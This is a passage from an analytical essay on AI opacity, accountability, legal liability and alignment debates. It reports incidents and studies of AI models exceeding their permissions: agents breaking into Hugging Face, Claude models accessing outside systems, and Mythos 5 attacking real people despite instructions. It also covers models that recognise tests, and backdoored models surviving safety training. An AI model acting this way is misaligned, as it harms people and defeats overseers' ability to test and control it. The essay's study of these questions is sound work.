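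The first premise is broadly right. An appeal court can assess whether a judge's written reasons justify a sentence without knowing what else influenced the judge. But people look behind stated reasons when they suspect dishonesty or prejudice. In a discrimination case, a lawyer may examine an employer's emails and compare how it treated other applicants.

Nisbett and Wilson's work supports the second premise. Whether the third holds depends on the cause of the opacity. A model's weights are far more accessible than a brain, but people have a working theory of each other and no comparable theory of models. An algorithm that adds up five facts is more transparent than any loan officer, while a large language model may be less transparent than one.

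The fourth premise is harder to apply, because human and automated decisions differ in other ways that might justify different standards.

The first difference is that people share a psychology with one another. If a loan officer explains that she refused an applicant because of his debts, people can guess how she would treat someone with smaller debts. They also know the sorts of things that might mislead her, such as tiredness or a dislike of his accent. A model could give the same explanation and then refuse someone with no debts because of the format of their address. Testers can reduce this difference by checking whether the model's stated reasons predict its decisions in thousands of new cases. The difference is therefore a reason to demand more testing, but not necessarily an account of every weight.

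An official who invents reasons can lose their job or go to prison, and knowing this may make them more careful. A model can't be punished in these ways, so any penalty has to fall on the people who built or used it. However, the Horizon case shows that fear of consequences can also encourage concealment. Ismay's warning about a review concerned what would happen if the Post Office had to admit doubt.

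Institutions that use the same model also make correlated errors. If five banks each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same model, all five will refuse one in ten. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that an arbitrary decision becomes a more serious moral problem when it shuts someone out of a whole range of opportunities. Human officials' mistakes are not independent either, because officials share prejudices, but five officials are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes, as five copies of a model would.

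Scale strengthens the case further. A loan officer who decides 2,000 applications a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong will harm two people. A model with the same error rate that decides ten million applications will harm 10,000. A month of investigation might be excessive for the officer's two mistakes, but it could prevent thousands of the model's mistakes.

These differences justify asking more of a widely used model than of a single official, but not more of every algorithm than of every human process. A spreadsheet that helps one shopkeeper order milk needs little scrutiny, while a rulebook that thousands of officials follow can spread the same mistake across a country. Horizon needed close scrutiny because it ran in every post office in Britain, even though people had written its code and it contained no neural network.

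## Accountability for decisions nobody can explain

The Post Office eventually had to answer for Horizon in the High Court and at a public inquiry. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as an actor, either a person or an organisation, having to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum questions the actor and passes judgment, which may have consequences for the actor.

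The consequences can be informal. In many countries an ombudsman can't punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting people redress. But Bovens thinks that without the possibility of some consequence, the actor is only volunteering information. Transparency alone isn't accountability either, because an organisation can publish all its files without anyone in particular having to examine them.

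When a decision comes from an AI model, the actor is whoever built the model or chose to use it.

### What each kind of opacity blocks

Imagine a city council that uses a model to rank families waiting for social housing. One family drops from 40th place to 400th and appeals to a tribunal, which asks the council why.

If the council knows the reason but calls it confidential, the opacity is due to secrecy, and the tribunal can remove it by ordering the council to give the reason.

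The council may be willing to answer but have kept no copy of the model version it used that day. The tribunal again lacks information, and ordering the council to disclose it would not help. Questioning the council is also less effective, because nobody can check its claims by rerunning the ranking with one fact changed.

If the problem is complexity, the council might hand over all 40,000 rules of its ranking system. The tribunal then has the information, but can't work out in a one-day hearing which rules to ask about.

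If the model is a neural network, the council could supply every weight and activation, bring its best engineers to the hearing, and still be unable to give a reason for the decision. Even if the tribunal asks the right question, nobody has the theory needed to answer it.

The tribunal can still rule in all four cases. It can put the family back in 40th place without knowing why the model moved them. But it may struggle to decide whether anyone at the council was at fault.

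"Make it transparent" is therefore four different demands.

| Cause | What it blocks | What the tribunal would have to demand | Who could comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Information | Release what you know | The council or its supplier, at once |
| Lack of access | Information, and checks on the council's answers | Keep records and let an examiner run tests | The council or its supplier, but often only for future decisions |
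| Complexity | Useful questioning | Give a short description that answers the question, or use a smaller system | The designers, with time and money |
| Missing theory | A justification from the council | Find out what the parts of the model do | Perhaps nobody yet |

A penalty for disobeying a demand makes sense only if someone could have obeyed it. A law that required "transparency" without saying which kind would also let a company choose the easiest kind to provide. The council's supplier, for example, could publish the network's weights, which would not help the family understand the decision.

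Rost applies Bovens's conditions for accountability to COMPAS, the risk score with a secret formula used in the Loomis case. Trade secrecy prevents access to information about how the score is calculated. Rost finds that questioning is limited too, because neither the company nor the state has to justify errors before any established forum. Releasing the formula would therefore solve only part of the problem.

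### Trusting a process because it works

There may be good evidence that a result is right even when nobody can explain it. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) develops this idea for computer simulations under the name "computational reliabilism". It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Under computational reliabilism, researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results without following its steps, provided the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

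In Goldman's theory, a person doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek ask for more, because scientists do have to defend their methods. They list four sources of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model it is meant to solve. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
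- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. If they do, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one model.
- **A history of successes and failures.**
- **Expert knowledge.** This is weak evidence by itself, because one expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic.

Each source must itself be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of justification ends. They also can't measure how much reliability each source adds.

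Some of this evidence is harder to get for a trained network. Programmers can verify a weather simulation against the equations of fluid flow, but there are no equations for who will repay a loan. Validation also leaves out rejected applicants, who are the people with a reason to complain. If a bank accepts 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, it can count how many of the 7,000 repay, but it never learns how many of the other 3,000 would have done so.

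A system that has been reliable may also become unreliable in new conditions. Durán and Formanek expect a reliable process to stay reliable only in similar situations. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, explain that machine learning systems often perform poorly when input data differ even slightly from their training data. Image-recognition systems, for example, can fail to recognise objects in new lighting or against new backgrounds.

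Someone therefore has to judge whether a new situation is similar enough to earlier ones, which is difficult without a theory of what the network relies on. A network that detects cancer from non-medical marks on scans could work well for years in one hospital and fail in another that marks its scans differently, even if the patients, disease and scanners are the same. Past success was supposed to make a theory unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence without one.

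Regulators can partly make up for this by continuing to check a system after its release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, reviews evidence about a device before sale, collects reports of harm afterwards, and can order a recall. Rost judges that this arrangement meets all three of Bovens's conditions. It suits medical devices because a missed tumour usually comes to light, whereas a wrongly refused loan may never be discovered.

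A more basic objection is that a model's reliability doesn't justify a wrong decision to the person it affects. If a model decides 100,000 benefit claims and gets 99% right, it gets 1,000 wrong. The agency can truthfully tell each of those 1,000 people that its model is 99% reliable, but this doesn't show whether their own claim was decided correctly, because the agency could say the same to everyone whose claim the model rightly refused. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) points out that opacity makes it harder for people to contest a decision or get a better result next time, and that removing it may be a moral obligation if we owe people a justification for how we treat them.

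I think this objection succeeds against anyone who uses reliability as a complete answer to a complaint, but Durán and Formanek were writing about when researchers may believe a result, not about what officials owe citizens. The agency can cite reliability to defend its choice of model and also give the claimant a fresh decision. If the claim depends on income and rent, an official can look at those facts and decide again with reasons, without finding out why the model went wrong. This works less well when the decision is itself a prediction, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, because the official may predict less accurately than the model.

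### Using only models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a critic of COMPAS, proposed in 2019 that people avoid the problem by using only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. People can follow how these models work; examples include short decision trees and simple scoring formulas. Many developers assume that such models must be less accurate. According to Fleisher, Rudin replies that for many uses they are about as accurate as neural networks, so nothing justifies the opacity.

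A formula that used only two facts predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS. But this is weak evidence that simple models can replace neural networks, because COMPAS itself seems to have been fairly simple. To show that, researchers have to compare a simple model with a network on the same task.

The main alternative is to keep the opaque model and explain its decisions with a second, simpler one. A method called LIME explains one decision at a time by finding a simple formula that roughly matches the opaque model's answers for similar cases. It then uses the formula to estimate which facts mattered most. Critics call these explanations rationalisations, because the formula works differently from the opaque model and sometimes gives a different answer.

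Fleisher defends such methods by comparing them to idealised scientific models, which deliberately misdescribe the world but still help people understand it. A physicist can learn a lot about a falling ball while ignoring air resistance. The comparison works well for a developer who wants a general idea of what a network responds to. A rejected applicant needs more, because an approximation that is right about most applicants may be wrong about this one. If LIME suggests that the applicant's address counted against them, the bank should check by changing the address and rerunning the original network.

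Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to language models. Fleisher reports that many developers see a significant advantage in using neural networks for tasks such as translation and image recognition, and in these cases there does seem to be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A decision tree needs a fixed list of facts, which a tenant's letter explaining why the rent is late doesn't provide. Nobody knows how to write a short set of rules for interpreting such letters as well as a language model does.

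An organisation can keep the language model out of the final decision by using it only to extract facts from a tenant's letter, such as their income and the date they lost their job, and then applying a published rule to those facts. If the model records an income of £1,900 when the letter gives £900, the tenant can spot the mistake without knowing anything about neural networks. This only works if the organisation can state its criteria in advance, which is possible for rent support but much harder for judgements such as whether a parent is neglecting a child.

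A decision tree can have a million leaves, so banning neural networks would not guarantee readable decisions. A rule based on Rudin's proposal would have to require a test of whether the people concerned can use the model's reasons.

### Making someone pay

Courts can also make an organisation pay for harm that nobody can explain. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe three legal routes to compensation, which differ in what the victim has to prove. Under fault-based liability, the victim must show that someone caused the harm deliberately or carelessly. Under strict liability, the victim need only show that a risk for which the defendant is responsible led to the harm. Product liability lies in between, since the victim must show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

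Opacity makes defects in AI systems hard to prove. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that an expert would face serious technical difficulties even if the defendant cooperated fully and supplied the documentation, training data and logs. They therefore recommend easing the victim's burden of proof.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does this for product liability. It counts software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

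The directive has separate remedies for secrecy and for difficulties of proof. Suppose a household robot steered by a neural network drives into a man and breaks his hip. Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs and reports of similar accidents. The court must consider trade secrets when it decides how much disclosure is proportionate, and it can keep the evidence confidential. It can also order the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

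If the manufacturer hands over everything, the man's experts may still be unable to say why the robot didn't stop. The directive's other remedy applies when proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of "technical or scientific complexity". This phrase is broad enough to cover missing theory as well as complexity. The court must then presume whatever the man shows to be likely, whether that is a defect, a causal link between the defect and the injury, or both. He might use records showing that this model hits people far more often than other robots do. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that someone was steering the robot by remote control.

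The first presumption gives a secretive company a reason to disclose information. The second applies even if nobody has an explanation, so it can help the man even when the company has hidden nothing. How much it helps depends on what courts accept as "likely". It should make a bigger difference in countries where judges normally want near certainty than where they already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities.

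Manufacturers escape liability if they prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, even if nobody can explain it. If ordinary testing would have shown that a robot fails to stop for people in dark clothes, the manufacturer can't excuse itself by arguing that nobody knows why. The defence is more plausible for a failure that no known test would have found.

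The directive applies mainly to manufacturers and importers, so a deployer, such as a care home that bought the robot, would usually not be liable under it. However, an organisation counts as a manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use, and can count as one if it substantially modifies a system before putting it into service. Other deployers can be liable under national negligence laws. Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that using an unpredictable system may be negligent if its users can foresee dangerous results.

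There is a good argument for holding deployers liable as well. The care home decides where the robot goes and whether staff stay with it, and can do so well without understanding its weights. Wood and Rebera give the example of a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who checks the video can see that there is no weapon and prevent harm. But if the same system controls a weapon that is out of communication range, there may be nobody who can stop it. It would then be fair to blame the organisation that sent the weapon out, rather than a guard who had no chance to intervene.

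This kind of liability requires actors to explain their own conduct rather than the robot's. A court may never learn why the robot failed to stop, but the manufacturer can say which tests it ran, and the care home can say why it left the robot alone with residents.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover a refused loan, a lost job or a prison sentence, the decisions people most often complain they can't understand.

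Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand that the organisation provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

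This is less than an account of how the model produced its output. A bank could help an applicant understand the model's role by explaining that the model gave them 3 points out of 10, that the bank refuses anyone below 5, and that no employee looked at the case. Whether the bank must also explain why the model gave only 3 points depends on what courts count as a main element. If they require that explanation, a bank that can't explain its model may be unable to comply. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice has already required a usable explanation of automated credit decisions under data protection law.

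The start date of Article 86 has become less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has since moved the obligations for the relevant group of high-risk systems to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte says in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the amendments delay only some obligations, not the Act's general start date. A claimant could therefore argue that Article 86 already applies. An organisation could reply that a right concerning high-risk systems has little effect until the rules for those systems start. Until a court or regulator settles this, people can rely on the right with confidence only from December 2027.

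### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea that "rogue" AI was to blame. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

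Bonta also alleges that the models "do not behave predictably". This is compatible with the harm being foreseeable. The owner of a dog that has bitten several people can't predict whom it will bite next, but can foresee that it will bite someone if the gate is open. Bonta doesn't have to explain why any of the agents joined the attack. He would only have to show that OpenAI knew they might do something of this kind and failed to take adequate precautions. On this argument, a developer that can't predict what its models will do has a stronger duty to contain them.

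Most of the dispute is therefore about OpenAI's conduct. Bonta alleges that the company deliberately removes safeguards from models during tests, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Testers may have a good reason to remove safeguards, such as finding out what a model can do without them, but doing so makes containing the model more important. Emails, test plans and employees' testimony could show what OpenAI knew, even if nobody ever interprets the agents' activations.

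Secrecy is a large part of the case too. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta alleges that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes that it was secretive. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Even if other labs have the same problem, that wouldn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, and it could make the attack look more foreseeable.

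Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, and the order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more. The court could count far more violations if it treated every misleading statement to a customer separately.

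## Arguments about AI safety that rest on opacity

California's complaint uses the unpredictability of OpenAI's models to argue for stricter precautions. Others draw much broader conclusions from how visible or understandable neural networks are. Optimists argue that AI should be fairly easy to control because its developers can read and change everything inside it, while pessimists argue against building the most advanced models because nobody understands them.

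### The white-box argument

In September 2023 Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, made the optimistic argument in an essay against pausing AI research. Belrose and Quintin Pope extended it that November in "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They were writing about alignment, which means getting an AI to act reliably as people intend. The argument runs roughly as follows:

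1. People who have a neural network can read and change every weight in it, which nobody can do with a brain.
2. Gradient descent uses all of this access. It calculates how to adjust every weight so that the network does better on whatever measure the developers choose.
3. A secret hostile plan takes up part of the network without improving its score, and gradient descent favours the simplest solution that scores well.
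4. Gradient descent therefore tends to remove such plans.
5. Parents and schools have much cruder methods, yet most people grow up reasonably considerate.
6. AIs should therefore be easier to align than people.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is much more pessimistic about AI but accepts the first premise. Even a mouse has far too many neurons for anyone to measure and manipulate them all. However, the premise is true only for people who have the weights, not for an auditor with black-box access.

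The premise may also be less useful for future systems. Byrnes expects the most powerful ones to keep learning as they work, as brains do, so that reading the morning newspaper would change their weights. Tests of an earlier version might no longer apply. Belrose replied in a comment on Byrnes's post that testers could let such a system learn in different environments and see what happens. That would help, but testers couldn't try every environment the system might encounter.

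### Changing a network without understanding it

One objection is that someone can have a network's weights without understanding them. The weights come with no explanation of what they do, and researchers can spend months working out what a small part of a network does.

Belrose answers that developers can change a network without understanding it, because networks are differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error. The network with a single weight learned to triple its input this way, although nothing in the training program represented the idea of tripling. Pope has likewise said that the argument has almost nothing to do with interpretability research.

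This is a good defence of the second premise. But Belrose's original essay also claimed that people could analyse networks, not just manipulate them, "at essentially no cost". That is wrong, because analysing even small parts of networks has taken months of work. The ability to adjust a system is separate from the ability to understand it. Someone can tune a radio without knowing how it works, and a watchmaker without the right tools can understand a watch but not adjust it.

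Even manipulation is easy only if the developers can express the change they want as a score. A training program can easily score whether a system answers 6 when the input is 2, but scoring whether the system has hostile plans is much harder, because the program would need a way to recognise a hostile plan.

### When the score differs from the goal

Gradient descent improves whatever the developers measure, which may not be what they want. Sam Marks, later a co-author of the experiment on hidden objectives, raised this problem in another comment on Byrnes's post. Training that rewards answers for looking good to human evaluators may teach a model to deceive them, for example by making errors they won't notice.

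Suppose evaluators give a model 10 points for finishing a task, 2 points for admitting failure and nothing for a false claim of success that they catch. If they miss three false claims in ten, lying about a failed task earns 3 points on average, while admitting the failure earns 2. Training on these scores would push the model towards lying, even though gradient descent can read and adjust every weight. The fault is in the scoring, so better access to the network would not correct it.

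Marks also describes a case in which the score is accurate throughout training but the model still learns the wrong goal. If evaluators press a thumbs-up button whenever they are happy, a model could come to aim at making people happy or at getting the button pressed. Both aims earn the same score until the model has a chance to press the button itself, so the result of gradient descent depends on which aim a network learns more easily. Belrose and Pope think that human values are easy for networks to learn. Marks didn't rely on this, for lack of confidence in anyone's understanding of how networks learn.

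### Does training remove hidden plans?

The third premise has some support. After the network trained on clock arithmetic learned a better method, training eventually removed its memorised answers. Marks agrees with Belrose and Pope that gradient descent probably makes it hard for a network to retain reasoning that doesn't improve its score.

Gradient descent can change only what affects the score. When a neuron outputs 0 because its weighted sum is negative, a tiny change to its weights leaves the output at 0, so the slope of the error is zero and the error doesn't cause those weights to change. If part of a network stayed inactive on every training example, reducing the error would therefore never remove it. Developers often add a small penalty for large weights, which would gradually shrink the weights in such a part, but the part might survive if it also did something useful.

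Rost cites work in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. The deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training. This result is good evidence against assuming that later training will remove a hidden behaviour, but it doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by accident.

Byrnes notes that people can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it or losing it. This comparison is weaker evidence because, as Byrnes suggests, the brain may use a cruder learning method than gradient descent.

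The third premise also assumes that a hostile plan wouldn't improve the score. But a model with a goal its developers would disapprove of might do well in training precisely because it expected them to modify it otherwise. The plan would then improve the score, so gradient descent would tend to keep it. The premise doesn't rule this out, whether or not it is likely.

### Are people a fair comparison?

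Belrose and Pope find it striking that parents and schools succeed so well without access to children's brains. Byrnes thinks this gives upbringing too much credit. Children may become considerate mainly because evolution gave them drives that lead them to, much as it gave them four-chambered hearts. If so, the success of child-rearing is poor evidence that a crude method can align a mind that lacks those drives.

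Belrose and Pope's partial answer is that the brain's reward system directly adjusts neural connections. They see this as a simple natural form of white-box alignment, and think developers can play the reward system's role for an AI. Byrnes replies that nobody knows what the relevant drives are, so their simplicity doesn't help anyone copy them.

Even if AIs were easier to align than people, they might not be safe enough. Marks worries mainly about AIs much more capable than any human, whose work people would struggle to check. Byrnes adds that an easy alignment method would not protect anyone from a developer who didn't use it.

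The white-box argument is therefore a good reason to expect developers to have more influence over AIs than parents have over children, but it doesn't establish that they will use that influence well or could tell whether they had succeeded.

### Two statements that both sides can accept

Byrnes got tired of arguing about whether language models are black boxes or white boxes, and proposed that everyone stop using both terms. In their place, Byrnes offered two statements that both sides should be able to accept:

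- **A.** If a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, explaining why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades. If an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers could probably explain why fairly quickly.
- **B.** Someone who trains a language model can see all its weights and activations and can run gradient descent on it. Nobody can do this with a living brain.

A commenter, Kaj Sotala, thought researchers might have good tools for answering the "apple" question in less than a decade. Researchers have since used attribution graphs to answer some questions of this kind, though far from all.

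Statement A is about complexity and missing theory, while statement B is about the access that people who train models have to them. Belrose's "white box" and the pessimists' "black box" can therefore both accurately describe the same weights. Byrnes points out that neither statement is enough to make someone optimistic or pessimistic about AI, though either could be part of a longer argument.

Replacing the two terms makes the disagreement easier to locate but doesn't end it. Developers can shape a network without a theory of how it works, but they need either such a theory or good evidence from tests to check the result. The pessimists doubt that developers have enough of either.

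### The argument from opacity to danger

A reader's comment on *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* makes the pessimistic argument briefly. Any real superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people, would be a black box, so we "could never be certain" that it posed no threat to humanity's existence. People who want to stop the development of advanced AI often make a fuller version:

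1. Nobody understands how the most advanced AI models produce their behaviour.
2. If nobody understands a system, nobody can rule out that it will cause a catastrophe.
3. Nobody should build or deploy a system unless someone can rule this out.
4. Nobody should therefore build or deploy the most advanced AI models.

The argument works only if a model is opaque to everyone, including its developers, so it depends on a lack of theory or on complexity that no short description can capture. Secrecy and lack of access can't support the first premise. If a company understood its model but kept the explanation secret, the right response would be to make the company disclose it, at least to a regulator. If the model were opaque only to outsiders who lacked access, they could ask for more.

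The reader's comment goes further, claiming that people could have no direct insight into any mind more intelligent than their own, which would make a superintelligence essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. But greater ability doesn't by itself make a system opaque. Deep Blue played better chess than its builders, yet they could have stated what every number inside it meant.

The second premise is too broad. Nobody understood the modular addition network before Nanda explained it, but it couldn't cause a catastrophe because it could only output a number from 0 to 112. People can sometimes rule out a catastrophe by limiting what a system can affect.

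However, limits can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the open internet. A safety argument that relies on such a limit therefore needs evidence that the limit works.

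### How much can testing rule out?

Tests can answer part of the pessimists' argument by showing what a model can do. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter much how it would respond to a terrorist. But these tests can miss a skill that the model didn't use.

If a model does have dangerous abilities, testers have to find out whether it would use them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, considers this a much harder scientific problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed cases, which is useful evidence about those models in that role but can't rule out sabotage in other circumstances.

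The strength of such evidence depends partly on the number of tests. Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent test tasks without causing harm, and the tasks are a fair sample of its real work. If it caused harm in one task in 1,000 on average, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all, so testers could be fairly confident that the true rate was lower. But over ten million real tasks, a rate just below that would still mean nearly 10,000 harmful failures.

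Whether this is acceptable depends on what a failure does. Doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without a settled theory of how they work, because they could see how patients responded and change their methods after a death. Durán and Formanek had this kind of reliability in mind. It works best when failures are small, visible and separate from each other. It can't work for a failure that nobody would survive or be able to reverse, because people couldn't learn from the first one.

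The third premise sets an impossible standard if "rule out" requires certainty, because nobody can be certain that a new vaccine or bridge is safe. A more reasonable version would require the probability of catastrophe to be very low, but we can't infer that probability from opacity. A person who doesn't understand a model has no grounds for confidence that it is safe, but can't conclude from that alone that it is likely to cause a disaster. Pessimists need other evidence for that, such as signs that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

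The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Belrose placed it on people who want to halt research, because societies don't normally stop new technologies. The reader who commented on Belrose's argument placed it on people who claim a superintelligence can be aligned. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that people can keep control of it without drastic policies. This comparison is most convincing for systems whose failures people can notice and correct.

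The pessimists' argument does support the narrower conclusion that, if one failure could be irreversible, a good record in tests isn't enough to justify using a model that nobody understands. Developers would also need strong evidence that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that outside limits would prevent it, or that the model's internal workings make it very unlikely.

### What interpretability can add to a safety case

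A safety case is a developer's written argument that a system is safe, presented with evidence for others to examine. Interpretability research could supply some of that evidence.

Amodei's 2025 essay on interpretability set the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027, and described progress as a race against the models' growing intelligence. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that this race might be winnable, because biologists have learned a great deal about living things from imperfect measurements, while AI researchers can observe every part of a network and run as many experiments as their resources allow. Goodfire, which sells interpretability work, also guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world were working on the subject full-time. The company accepts that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers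 will be able to explain.

Nanda was less hopeful in another 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which argues that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour are likely to give very high confidence that an advanced model isn't deceiving people. Nanda still wanted researchers to use interpretability as one of several layers of protection, since each layer might catch problems the others missed.

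The limits are clearest when an investigation finds nothing. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a hidden goal, and an interpretability tool detects half of these without false alarms. If the tool flags a model, the developers know it has a hidden goal. If it doesn't, the chance that the model has one falls only from 10% to about 5%, because 5 of the 95 models that pass still do. In practice, developers don't know how many hidden goals a tool misses. They can estimate this by planting goals in models, as in the auditing experiment at Anthropic, but goals that arise by accident may be harder to find.

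Interpretability is more useful for checking a particular step in a safety case. If a developer argues that a model is safe because it behaved well in tests, an obvious weakness is that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic examined this possibility in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The researchers found activation patterns associated with recognising artificial situations. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests.

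The result is evidence that the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Testers who saw only the original answers could not have measured this effect. To measure it, the researchers had to identify the right patterns, though they didn't need a complete theory of the model. They couldn't be sure that they had found all the patterns or that suppressing them changed nothing else.

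### A model that responds to the test

Rost treats "adversarial opacity" as a separate form of opacity, in which a system detects that someone is evaluating it and changes its behaviour. Rost cites research in which advanced models recognised safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy. This is one reason Rost doubts that full access to the most advanced models would be enough.

Tests can provide much weaker evidence when a model recognises them. Suppose a model recognises 80% of 3,000 test tasks and always behaves well in those. Only the other 600 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. A model that failed in one in 1,000 real tasks would have about a 55% chance of passing all 600, compared with about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 if it recognised none of them. If it recognised every test, it would be certain to pass, and adding more tests of the same kind would make no difference.

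A recent incident shows that the effect can also go the other way. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside a cybersecurity exercise run by UK AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that nobody was harmed. The model had described its targets as simulated. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, shortly after the incident, the institute didn't yet know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

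Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation in a simulation. They took a summary of the model's earlier work, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise, and restarted the model from that summary. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the target.

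After about four additions, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so anyway in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

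These results make it unlikely that a simple factual mistake explains what Mythos 5 did. The researchers suggest that it may have engaged in "motivated reasoning", finding bad reasons to conclude its approach was acceptable. However, the experiments were themselves simulations, and the models might have detected this. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

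A model that suspects it is being tested may therefore become more careful, because it thinks someone is checking its conduct, or less careful, because it thinks its targets are imaginary. Newer Claude models attacked less in these experiments, but the number of attacks alone can't show why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

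### Is this a fifth kind of opacity?

Systems could detect tests and change their behaviour long before language models existed. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The opacity came from secrecy, since people at the company knew what the software did. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road.

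The developers of a language model may not know that it behaves differently when it suspects a test, or why. The model could be keeping this secret from them only if it knew what it would do in real use, and the gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is a reason to doubt this. The developers can also read the model's activations without its cooperation, but they lack a theory for identifying which activations represent the suspicion of a test and predicting how the model would behave without that suspicion.

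Testers may also lack access to the situations in which people will use the model, which is separate from lacking access to its internals. A model's outputs depend only on its weights, its inputs and any random choices, so if testers could reproduce a real task exactly, the model could not distinguish the test from real use. This is hard to do safely, because a realistic test of an AI agent may need real websites and real people, who could be harmed. The UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

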